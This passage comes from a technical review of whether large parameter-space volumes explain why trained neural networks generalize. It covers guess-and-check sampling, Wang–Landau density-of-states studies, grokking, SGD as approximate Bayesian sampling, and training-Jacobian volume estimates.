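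The large starting weights made SGD stop too early. In a two-class problem, the loss on one example is ln(1 + e^−m), where m is the correct class's output minus the other class's output. The size of this loss's slope is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.45 at m = 0.2 but only 2 × 10⁻⁹ at m = 20. Large weights produce large outputs, so SGD almost stops moving once it has classified all 16 images correctly, even if the boundary between the classes runs close to some of them. Guess and check is unaffected because scaling a whole layer of these ReLU networks doesn't change the predicted class.

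Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. For such small training sets, the best solutions evidently fill only a small part of the interpolating volume, yet SGD finds them. Volume still matters, because a random interpolating network scored 82.8%, compared with 50% for chance. That gain is about 70% of SGD's gain over chance.

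### Comparing wide and narrow networks

A second disagreement is about how to normalize the loss. The same scaling can push the loss of any interpolating network toward zero, so the raw loss can't be used to compare such networks. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, taken from the largest gradient they found on the training and test images.

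Width affects the two normalizations differently. The 4 × 4 and 400 × 400 identity matrices both leave their input unchanged, but their Frobenius norms are 2 and 20. As networks found by guess and check got wider, their accuracy rose at a fixed value of Chiang and colleagues' loss but fell at a fixed value of Peleg and Hein's loss.

The average accuracy over all the kept networks avoids this ambiguity. Peleg and Hein measured it for three architectures, with up to 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. For guess and check, accuracy stayed about the same at all widths, apart from a slight rise for the narrowest networks in one case. The probability of fitting the training data also stayed about the same. SGD's accuracy clearly improved with width. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check, while SGD's accuracy stayed level or also fell.

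These effects don't seem to be general. In *Do neural networks need gradient descent to generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorization, in which a product of matrices has to reproduce some measurements of an unknown matrix. They prove that guess and check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider and better as the factorization gets deeper, meaning it has more matrices. In an early density-of-states study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) also found that the typical interpolating solution on a small spiral dataset had high test accuracy, and that this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

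### Why random solutions can generalize at all

A theorem in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) gives a reason to expect good solutions to dominate once there is enough data. It assumes that some narrow network, the teacher, labels all inputs correctly. The student is a wider network with random weights, and p is the probability that it computes the same function as the teacher.

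A copy of the teacher always fits the training data, so guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average. The draws don't depend on the data, so the method in effect picks from a list of about 1/p functions that was fixed in advance. A function that errs on more than a share ε of all inputs fits N random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N, or roughly e^(−εN). The chance that any bad function on the list fits is then about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once εN is well above ln(1/p). The exact condition is

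N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

If it holds, a random interpolating student has a true risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

This is useful because p can be much larger than the student's size suggests. Take a network with d inputs, one hidden layer and no biases, and let each weight have one of q possible values, including zero. The student computes the teacher's function if k of its h hidden units copy the teacher's k units and the outgoing weights of all the others are zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then have any value, so only dk + h weights are fixed and p is at least q^−(dk+h).

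With 100 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and four values per weight, this fixes 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights. About 20,900 examples are enough for a true risk below 10% with 95% confidence. A bound that counts all the student's weights would require about 1.4 million. The theorem also limits the volume of bad solutions, which shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, at most about one part in 10^211 of the interpolating volume has a true risk above 10%, except for extremely unlucky training sets.

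The weak point is the teacher, because nobody knows how large one would have to be for real images. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their bound would match the 30% test error of a standard ResNet-18 if there were a perfect teacher with an eighth of ResNet-18's channels, or about 241,000 parameters. It seems doubtful that such a small network could label ImageNet without mistakes. They also extend the theorem to continuous weights, but this requires the training data to lie a certain distance from the teacher's boundaries. In their tests with Gaussian data, that distance was so small that the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

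The theorem is compatible with the results of Peleg and Hein. With 16 examples, its guarantee is vacuous for any realistic teacher, so typical solutions may well be mediocre.

### Wang–Landau sampling

Testing the hypothesis on larger training sets requires a method that can find interpolating solutions without waiting for a lucky draw. Wang–Landau sampling does this with a random walk that avoids the common combinations of accuracies and so spends as much time on the rare ones. For a network whose weights are all 1 or −1, the procedure is:

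1. Divide the possible pairs of training and test accuracy into bins. Set the estimate of ln g to 0 in every bin, set a visit counter for each bin to 0, and set a step size s to 1.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), where g_old and g_new are the current estimates for the old and new bins. Otherwise, restore the old weights.
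4. Add s to the estimate of ln g in the bin where the walk now is, and add 1 to that bin's counter.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the counters are nearly equal, for example until the lowest is at least 80% of the average. Then halve s, reset the counters and continue.
6. Stop when s is very small. Pakman and colleagues stopped at 2⁻¹⁷, or about 0.000008.

Suppose one bin contains a million networks and another contains only one. A walk that accepted every change would visit the single network about once in a million steps. With the correct g, the walk always accepts a move to that network, but accepts only one in a million proposals to leave it, so it spends equal time in both bins. Equal counters therefore suggest that the estimate of g is right up to a constant factor. If the walk covers all the bins, we can find that constant by scaling g so that its values sum to 2^n, the number of possible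 settings of n binary weights.

A single walk can take very long to cross a wide range of accuracies. Replica exchange divides the range into overlapping windows and gives each window its own walker. If walkers 1 and 2 are both in an overlap, in bins x and y, they swap their networks with probability

min(1, g₁(x)g₂(y) / [g₁(y)g₂(x)])

where g₁ and g₂ are their separate estimates. A network can therefore travel through the whole range even though each walker stays in its window. At the end, the researchers shift the separate curves of ln g up or down until they agree in the overlaps.

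In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) used Wang–Landau sampling to count how many weight settings produce each training error in binary networks with zero or one hidden layer. For random inputs labelled by another network, the counts followed a bell curve centred on 50% error. When the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the counts fell almost linearly on both sides of the peak. For artificial data in two well-separated clouds on opposite sides of the origin, most settings classified nearly all points correctly or nearly all incorrectly, so the counts peaked near 0% and 100% error. Mislabelling some of the points moved these peaks toward 50%.

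The total volume that fits a training set therefore depends strongly on how the data are arranged and labelled. But Mele and colleagues didn't record test accuracy, so their results don't show which of the fitting networks generalize.

### The high-entropy advantage

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, added test performance and used continuous weights. They treat the parameters as particles that move according to

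d²θ/dt² = −∇S

where S is the current estimate of the entropy for the network's training loss and test performance. This force pushes the network away from combinations it has already visited often. Test accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the force.

They studied networks with up to about a million parameters on four tasks: arithmetic, tabular data, image recognition and language modelling. At each training loss, they compared the test performance where the density of states peaks with the test performance of conventionally trained networks. At low training loss, the peak was generally at similar or better test performance. They call this the high-entropy advantage, and the 2026 journal version offers it as an explanation of why networks generalize. The advantage was larger in narrow networks. Peleg and Hein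 found that SGD improves with width, which may explain why the advantage had faded by a width of 1,000 in one example.

These volumes depend on an arbitrary limit on the range of the parameters, which Yang and colleagues had to set because the space of continuous weights is infinite. If every weight can range from −b to b, almost all of the volume consists of networks with a root-mean-square weight of about 0.58b. The results therefore describe networks with weights of roughly that size, and the peak could move if the limits changed.

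### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Guess-and-check experiments with up to 32 training examples had given evidence against the volume hypothesis, while molecular-dynamics experiments on much larger datasets had supported it. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference, so they tested dataset sizes in between.

The experiments used binary weights, which avoid the need to choose limits because there are finitely many networks to count. The base network has 75,958 weights in a small convolutional layer, a hidden layer with 64 units and an output layer. A wider version has 128 hidden units, and a deeper one has a second convolutional layer. The training sets contain 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), divided equally among ten classes, and the test sets contain 10,000.

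For the base network on MNIST, the typical interpolating solution had a test accuracy of 28.5% with 30 training images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Gradient descent on the full training set reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%, so its lead fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. The table gives this lead for all the networks, and its last two columns give the typical solution's error rate divided by that of gradient descent, calculated from the same accuracies.

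| Data and network | Lead, 30 images | Lead, 300 images | Lead, 600 images | Error ratio, 30 images | Error ratio, 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
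| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The lead shrank in every case between 30 and 300 images, so the trend is clear for very small datasets, but it is uncertain for larger ones. Between 300 and 600 images, the lead grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network on MNIST, although the accuracy of gradient descent varied by several points between runs. When Pakman and colleagues trained with small batches (SGD), the lead grew by about a point or less in three of the six cases over the same range.

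Gradient descent's lead in percentage points is also bound to shrink somewhat, because both methods approach 100% accuracy as the data increase. For the base network on MNIST, the typical solution made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell for all three networks. It also fell for the base network on MNIST when the comparison was with SGD, from 1.6 to 1.4. The evidence that optimization matters less with more data is therefore stronger for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST.

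Random sampling did not match gradient descent in any of these experiments. In every network, the density of states became more sharply peaked as the dataset grew, so typical solutions became more similar in accuracy. Wider networks had better typical solutions in almost every case, unlike in the guess-and-check experiments. The effect of depth was mixed.

The method currently requires too much computation to extend much further. Pakman and colleagues evaluated the full training and test sets after every proposed change. The longest run, for the wider network with 600 MNIST images, took 645 hours, or almost 27 days. Each walker made about 970 million proposals, which required about ten trillion image evaluations. Even so, the run covered only solutions with at most five training errors and a range of ten percentage points in test accuracy.

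The amount of training data is a plausible explanation for the earlier disagreement, but the experiments don't confirm it. The lead had not disappeared at the largest training set, which contained 1% of MNIST. The studies that disagreed also used different networks, measures and ways of choosing which solutions to compare. A convincing test would train the same network on increasing amounts of data, from a few dozen examples to the sizes at which Yang and colleagues found their advantage.

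### Grokking as a move toward larger total volume

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured how total volume changes between the memorizing and generalizing stages of grokking. They used a one-layer Transformer on three arithmetic tasks modulo 67, training on half of all number pairs. Mapping the volume for each of the two learnable tasks took roughly 6,000 to 8,000 GPU hours.

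On the learnable tasks, x + y and x² + y, training lowered the loss first and raised test accuracy only later. At low loss, most of the volume belonged to networks that generalize, so the memorizing network was in an unusually small part of the space. Zhang and colleagues found no entropy barrier between memorizing and generalizing, meaning that no range of test accuracies had less volume than the ranges on either side. They conclude that grokking is more like the slow settling of glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to arrange themselves, than like freezing, in which a substance has to cross a barrier between two stable states.

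Trained networks never learned the third task, x³ + xy² + y, and the typical low-loss network didn't generalize on it either. A large total volume therefore doesn't guarantee good generalization, and which solutions dominate depends on the task.

Two further experiments support the comparison with glass. When the researchers held the length of the weight vector at 30, which largely prevents grokking, conventional training stayed close to the typical solutions throughout. They also built an optimizer, WanD, that applies the Wang–Landau force using only the training loss. A network trained with WanD generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as quickly as with AdamW, and with almost no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. The length of its weight vector grew to about 175, so small weights are not necessary for generalization on this task. However, WanD is sensitive to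 its settings and becomes unstable close to generalization.

There could be a barrier in parameter space even though this map shows none, because each bin combines all networks with similar loss and accuracy, wherever they are. Two neighbouring bins can both be huge while the passages between them are narrow or far from the trained network. Zhang and colleagues reasonably attribute the slowness to the tiny gradients at low loss, but their map can't show whether the cause is those gradients or passages that are hard to reach.

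These results and Fan and colleagues' finding that the region around a single network shrinks during grokking can both be true if there are many more generalizing regions than memorizing ones. Suppose there are 10^1,000 memorizing regions with a volume of 10^−10,000 each, and 10^4,000 generalizing regions with a volume of 10^−12,000 each. When a network moves from a memorizing region to a generalizing one, the volume around it falls by 2,000 orders of magnitude, even though the total volume of generalizing regions is 10^−8,000, compared with 10^−9,000 for memorizing regions.

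Even a single connected region can produce this pattern if it is long and curved. A disc of radius 1 has an area of 3.1, and a ring of radius 100 that is only 0.1 wide has an area of 63. But a straight line from a point halfway across the ring's width leaves the ring within a distance of 7.6, so the star domain around that point has an area of less than 1.6. A network that moved from the disc to the ring would have a smaller star domain around it but be in a much larger region.

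Neither explanation has direct support yet. The two studies used different networks and different measures, and Fan and colleagues' estimates mostly reflect the typical radius. Measuring both volumes on the same network during grokking would show whether they move in opposite directions.

Later work by part of the same group turns from total volume to the size of individual basins, but does not measure that size. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two networks, one from Wang–Landau sampling and one trained by AdamW. Both had perfect test accuracy on addition modulo 67 and weight vectors of length 30. The researchers then kept training each network on the original data while also training it to memorize 500 random examples. The AdamW network's test accuracy on the original task fell to about 75%, while the sampled network's was still about 95%, even though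 most of its weight matrices changed more. Zhang, Chan and colleagues suggest that the sampled network stayed inside a larger basin.

This is possible, but a high total volume doesn't imply a large basin around any particular network. The comparison also seems to involve only one starting network of each kind, and their training losses differed (about 0.37 for the sampled network and 0.14 for the other). The sampled network also made much broader use of its attention and hidden layers, which could have protected it whatever the size of its basin. Estimating the KL neighbourhoods of both networks before the extra training would be a more direct test.

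## From larger volume to more likely to be found

Knowing that one set of solutions is larger than another doesn't tell us which of them training will find. Fan and colleagues split the usual explanation of generalization into two assumptions: flat minima generalize better, and gradient descent is biased toward minima with large volumes. The second assumption itself needs four premises:

1. Distinct solutions occupy distinct regions of parameter space.
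2. These regions have finite volumes under a single measure, and there is a good reason to use that measure.
3. The estimates rank the volumes correctly.
4. Training reaches a region with a probability that rises with its volume.

### Do distinct solutions have distinct regions?

Low-loss paths join most trained networks, so there may be no boundary between one solution and the next, in which case we have to choose where each solution ends. A comment under *Hessian and Basin volume* gives the example of a network that classifies fruit by type and ripeness. One part computes the fruit's average colour and another part uses the result. The first part can express the colour in any coordinates as long as the second part compensates, so the network can change gradually from one version to another without raising the loss.

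Hebbar's basin segment makes the cut by multiplying the valley's width by the distance one can move along it before the behaviour on validation data changes. A linear model with two weights, whose output is ux₁ + vx₂, shows how this works. If the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 1, the loss is

L(u, v) = ½(u + v − 1)²

The loss is zero along the whole line u + v = 1. At a loss threshold of 0.01, the valley around the line is 0.2 wide and infinitely long. On a validation example with inputs (1, 0), the output is u. If we count a change of up to 0.1 in this output as the same behaviour, we can move 0.141 along the valley in either direction. The segment is then 0.283 long, with an area of about 0.057.

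The area depends on the tolerance for changes in behaviour. Halving the tolerance halves the area here, but in a valley with 950,000 dimensions it could reduce the volume by about 286,000 orders of magnitude. Networks' volumes can still be compared, because if the outputs change linearly over such distances, every network's volume shrinks by the same factor. Researchers should check that the ranking stays the same at several tolerances.

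The proposal fails on the loss ½(uv − 1)² from earlier sections. The network computes the same function all along the curve uv = 1, so no validation example ends the segment. The valley also narrows from a width of 0.20 at (1, 1) to 0.028 at (10, 0.1), so multiplying one width by a length gives the wrong area. A working version would have to integrate the width along the valley and use a measure that keeps the total finite.

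The KL neighbourhood is more practical, because it applies one criterion in every direction and doesn't require locating the valley first. But it doesn't divide the valley into separate solutions either. In the linear model, the segments centred on u = 0.50 and u = 0.55 share three quarters of their area. The KL neighbourhoods of two similar networks overlap in the same way, so adding their volumes would count the shared part twice.

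A better reply is to group networks by their predictions instead of by geometric boundaries. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) treats two networks that fit the training data as the same solution if they give the same labels to every example in a fixed test set. With two classes and 100 test images, there are 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 possible labellings. Each network produces exactly one of them, so the regions of parameter space that correspond to different labellings can't overlap, whether or not low-loss paths connect them.

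This makes the first premise defensible, but it changes which volume is relevant. The region for one labelling includes every network in parameter space that produces it, so the volume around a single trained network is only part of the total. The labelling also doesn't capture how networks differ on other inputs. Using more test images would help, but Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed.

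### Finite volumes and correct rankings

The main objection to the second premise is that Lebesgue volume depends on the choice of coordinates and is often infinite because of symmetries. The best reply is to weight volume by the initialization measure, which keeps every volume finite and describes where training starts. But this weighted volume is the probability that randomly initialized weights land in a region, which can be very different from the probability that training ends there.

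Suppose a model has one weight x, initialized from a standard Gaussian, and the loss is ½(x − 10)². The loss is below 0.005 when x is between 9.9 and 10.1. The initial weight lands in that interval with probability about 2 × 10⁻²³, but gradient descent with a small step size reaches the interval from every starting point.

One objection to the third premise is that the estimates are lower bounds, and the amount they miss depends on a region's shape. Defenders can reply that some rankings hold across several thresholds and estimators, as with the poisoned ConvNeXt. Because an elaborate preconditioner might happen to suit one network better than another, Scherlis and Belrose always show the plain estimate next to the preconditioned one, though a ranking could be wrong even when both estimates agree on it.

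### Four versions of the claim about training

The table lists several versions of the fourth premise, that training favours larger regions. Scherlis and Belrose state the first three, and the last comes from Fan and colleagues.

| Version | Claim | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, or Bayesian | The chance of ending at a point depends only on the starting distribution and the loss there | Two points that match in both but that training reaches at different rates |
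| Between basins | The chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the initialization measure of that region | Two regions of equal measure that training reaches at different rates |
| Volume outweighs preference | Training may prefer some low-loss regions, but differences in volume matter more | A smaller region that training reaches more often than a larger one |
| Modest bias | Within one loss landscape, gradient descent tends to find larger minima | No link between volume and frequency across many regions |

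In the strong version, training draws from the Bayesian posterior, whose density is proportional to

ρ(θ) · exp(−L(θ))

where ρ is the density of the starting distribution and L is the loss, here summed over the training examples. As *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains, the probability of drawing a point from a particular minimum is then proportional to the integral of this density over the surrounding basin. If the strong version were true, the fourth premise would follow almost immediately.

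Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds random noise of equal strength in every direction to each step, does sample from the posterior in principle. But Scherlis and Belrose note that it would take unrealistically long to explore a deep network's parameter space.

### Gradient descent does not sample from the posterior

Ordinary gradient descent departs from the posterior even on a simple quadratic loss with two parameters:

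L(x, y) = ½(4x² + y²)

If x and y start from a standard Gaussian and follow gradient flow for a time t, each x shrinks by a factor of e^(−4t) and each y by e^(−t). At t = 1, the standard deviation is 0.018 in x and 0.37 in y, so the distribution of networks is about 20 times as wide in the flat direction as in the steep one. At t = 2, it is about 400 times as wide. The posterior is never more than twice as wide in y as in x, whatever the weight on the loss.

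The points (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2) both have a loss of 0.02. The posterior density is 1.5% higher at the first point, because that point is closer to the centre of the starting distribution. After gradient flow up to t = 1, the density is about 2.6 million times higher at the second point. *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) describes the same effect in SGD, which can squeeze the distribution into filaments that are orders of magnitude narrower than the posterior in some directions.

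Noise corrects this only if it has the right form. If the noise is equally strong in both directions, the cloud settles into a shape that matches the posterior. In real networks, SGD's noise is stronger in directions where the loss is steeper. If the variance of the noise is proportional to the curvature, the stronger noise in the steeper direction cancels the stronger pull toward the minimum, and the cloud becomes a circle that doesn't reflect the difference in curvature. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size can approximate the posterior near an optimum, but how closely depends on its settings.

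The strong version is therefore false in general. But this loss has only one basin, which training always reaches, so the example doesn't show whether volume determines which basin training reaches when there are several.

### Choosing between basins

For two low-loss regions A and B, Scherlis and Belrose split the odds of ending in each into two terms:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [μ₀(A) / μ₀(B)] + log [f(A) / f(B)]

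Here μ₀ is the initialization measure of a region, and f is the average density of trained networks in the region, relative to the starting distribution. The first term compares the regions' volumes, and the second measures any bias that training adds toward one of them. The equation holds by definition, so the hypothesis is a claim about the second term. If A is 10 orders of magnitude larger than B but training favours B by 8 orders, A is still 100 times as likely as B. If training favours B by 12 orders instead, B is 100 times as likely as A.

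In the worst case, the second term cancels the first exactly. Suppose A is 1% wider than B in each of a million directions, which makes its volume 4,321 orders of magnitude larger, and the starting density is about the same in both. If a ridge halfway between them divides the starting distribution into two equal parts, gradient flow ends in each half the time, and the networks that reach B are packed more tightly than those that reach A.

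Gradient flow generally packs networks more tightly around sharp minima. In a quadratic basin, it multiplies any small volume by e^(−t·tr H) after time t, where tr H is the trace of the Hessian. In the two-parameter example the trace is 5, so the area shrinks by a factor of about 148 by t = 1. As many starting points can therefore lead to a smaller low-loss region as to a larger one.

How likely training is to find a solution depends on the probability that initialization picks a starting point that leads to it. Wu and colleagues stated their claim in this form and tried four starting distributions, with six runs each. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached average test accuracies between 79.1% and 84.6%, so the choice of distribution affected how good the solutions were but didn't lead to very bad ones.

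### Evidence from a million training runs

The best reply to the ridge example is that real landscapes may not resemble it. Mingard and colleagues tested this by comparing how often SGD finds each labelling of a test set with the probability that random weights that fit the training data produce the same labelling. They treat how often SGD finds a labelling as a measure of the size of its basin of attraction, so the comparison addresses the fourth premise directly.

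In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to classify the digits in 10,000 MNIST images as odd or even. They ran SGD a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run as soon as the network made no training errors. For the random networks, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates a network with infinitely wide layers.

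The two methods mostly found the same labellings of the 100 test images. The 913 labellings that both found made up 97.7% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. For these labellings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, even though the average labelling has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Four other optimizers, including Adam, gave broadly similar results. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, reported similar agreement for small networks learning Boolean functions, but also possible signs that SGD sometimes diverges from random sampling.

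This is the strongest evidence for the fourth premise, but the 913 matching labellings make it look more extensive than it is. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are roughly independent, so the probability of a labelling is close to a product of 100 separate error rates. If the two methods tend to misclassify the same images, they will automatically agree on hundreds of labellings.

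A million runs are also too few to measure probabilities much below one in a million. The agreement therefore covers only the most common labellings, and Mingard and colleagues call its extension to rare ones a conjecture. Bad solutions whose volumes are thousands of orders of magnitude smaller would never appear. Pakman and colleagues add that treating SGD as a Bayesian sampler relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that don't directly apply to real networks.

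Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by arguing that when volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, other influences on training are too weak to reverse their order. They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, where mutation tends to reach the shapes that random sequences produce most often. The comparison fits because neither process has to run long enough to reach a steady state.

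If they are right, the agreement should weaken when volumes differ less. They tested this by randomizing 20% of the training labels, which greatly weakened the random networks' preference for low-error labellings. The average test error rose to 13.4% for SGD, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Labellings found by both methods still covered 99.3% of the Gaussian process's results but only 24.3% of SGD's. The correlation became tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Volume therefore seems to be a good guide to training when data are plentiful and clean, but a poorer one when labels are noisy or data are scarce, as in the guess-and-check experiments.

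### A theory of limited access

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, offer a theoretical reply. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are harder to reach than others. Within a region where the diffusion coefficient D is roughly constant, the model settles into a density proportional to

exp(−γL(θ) / D)

where L is now the average loss and γ sets the strength of the pull downhill. This is the part of the posterior that depends on the loss, but at a different temperature. With γ = 1, a loss that is higher by 0.01 lowers the density by a factor of 2.7 if D is 0.01 and by a factor of about 22,000 if D is 0.001. D depends on the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the low-loss volume shrinks with the threshold, and on how much of that volume SGD can actually reach.

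The model explains how SGD could resemble a Bayesian sampler without being one. But it assumes large batches and a steady state, while Mingard and colleagues mostly stopped training at the first perfect fit. It also describes only how networks spread out within a region, and doesn't show that the odds of ending up in one distant region rather than another follow their volumes.

### What the training Jacobian could measure

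Counting outcomes works only for solutions that training finds repeatedly. For a single large network, Scherlis and Belrose suggest using the training Jacobian to measure the neighbourhood of starting points that lead to the same final behaviour. The training Jacobian is the matrix

J = ∂θ_T / ∂θ₀

whose entries describe how each final parameter θ_T changes when one of the starting parameters θ₀ changes slightly. Training turns a small ball of starting points into an ellipsoid, and the singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the ball along each axis. For gradient flow on a quadratic loss, J = exp(−Ht). In the two-parameter example at t = 1, the singular values are 0.018 and 0.37. A completely flat direction would have a singular value of 1, because training leaves it alone.

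Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed the full training Jacobian for a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters. About 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1. Around 750 were clearly smaller, and around 500 were larger, which means training magnified small differences between starting points in those 500 directions. Changes along the roughly 3,000 directions with singular values near 1 had almost no effect on predictions for test images, but did affect predictions for white noise. These directions were similar for different starting weights, and even when the training labels were shuffled.

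If V_end is the volume of a small region around the trained network, such as its KL neighbourhood, the starting points that lead there have a volume of about

V_start ≈ V_end / |det J|

The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values, so the 3,000 preserved directions hardly affect it, but the others could change it greatly. If two such networks have singular values that differ by 1% on average, their starting volumes differ by an extra 21 orders of magnitude, which current measurements of V_end would not detect. Multiplying V_start by the starting density at θ₀ gives an initialization probability. This avoids the problem in the one-weight example, where the trained weight was far from any likely starting value.

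The formula is accurate only while training responds linearly to changes in the starting point. Belrose and Scherlis found that, along a typical preserved direction, the response was linear for changes of any size from 0.001 to 1,000. Along the most magnified direction, the linear approximation broke down for changes between 0.1 and 1. Beyond the linear range, researchers would have to retrain the network to find the edge of the region. Halving the search interval 20 times along each of 100 directions would take about 2,000 training runs, which is feasible for a small network. The result would still cover only one neighbourhood of starting points, and others far away may lead to the same behaviour.

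Computing J is expensive. For a LeNet-5 image network with 61,706 parameters, the matrix has more than 3.8 billion entries, and finding its singular values took hundreds of CPU-days. Maclaurin and colleagues had already found a way to estimate the determinant without the matrix. For gradient descent with step size α, the logarithm of the determinant is a sum over the training steps:

log |det J| = Σ log |det(I − αH_t)|

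where H_t is the Hessian at step t. Two multiplications of H_t by a random vector are enough to estimate a lower bound on each term, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. They applied the method to networks with up to two million parameters.

The bound requires α times every curvature to stay below about 0.68, and the analysis assumes that no two starting points end at the same place. Large step sizes can violate both conditions. Noise from the random vectors might also hide small differences between networks. Still, applying this method to a normal and a poisoned network would be a sensible first test of whether the preference term is small compared with the difference in volume.

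### Is the hypothesis a tautology?

Pakman and colleagues make the more basic criticism that the volume hypothesis is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a fundamental explanation. The training set alone doesn't determine which regions count as good, because that also depends on the new data. They see large good regions as a consequence of simplicity bias, which is a well-defined property of an architecture and its starting distribution.

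The criticism applies to some statements of the hypothesis. If we define a basin as all the starting points that lead to a solution, then "training finds good solutions because their basins are large" is true by definition. Reversing all the labels in a two-class test set would also swap the good and bad regions without changing the network or its training data.

A defender can answer the charge of tautology by fixing the test data and the measure in advance. The claim that typical random solutions do as well as trained ones is then testable. It is not a tautology, because it failed in Pakman and colleagues' experiments with 30 MNIST images, where gradient descent did far better than the typical random solution.

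Simplicity bias also depends on the data, because it explains good generalization only if the true pattern is simple in the way the architecture favours. It describes random networks, so applying it to trained ones still requires the premise that training finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Defenders of the volume explanation should nevertheless concede that simplicity bias is the deeper explanation.

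The hypothesis also predicts that the choice of optimizer affects generalization. Scherlis and Belrose reason that natural gradient descent, which measures steps by how much they change the network's outputs, partly cancels the architecture's bias toward simple functions. They therefore expect it to generalize worse than SGD, and they expect Adam, which they see as an approximation to it, to be somewhat affected too. Mingard and colleagues found only modest differences between optimizers, so any such effect was small on their tasks.

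### What a comparison of two volumes should report

A sound comparison of two volumes needs at least the following information:

- The training data, training loss and training accuracy of both networks.
- The definition of the region, including the threshold and the inputs used to measure behaviour, with results for several thresholds. The report should also state whether the volume belongs to one neighbourhood or to all networks with the same behaviour.
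- The measure and the coordinates, together with the size of the weights in each layer and any treatment of symmetries. For a Gaussian measure, this includes its width.
- The estimator's settings, such as the number of directions, the precision of the radii and any limit on the search distance. The report should also give results with and without a preconditioner, and the share of the total that comes from the largest sample.
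- The spread across training runs with different starting weights and data samples. Fan and colleagues, for example, averaged ten seeds in their comparisons of small and large datasets.
- For any claim about what training finds, the optimizer, batch size, step size and stopping rule, and either how often training reached each kind of solution or an estimate of the starting volume that leads to it.
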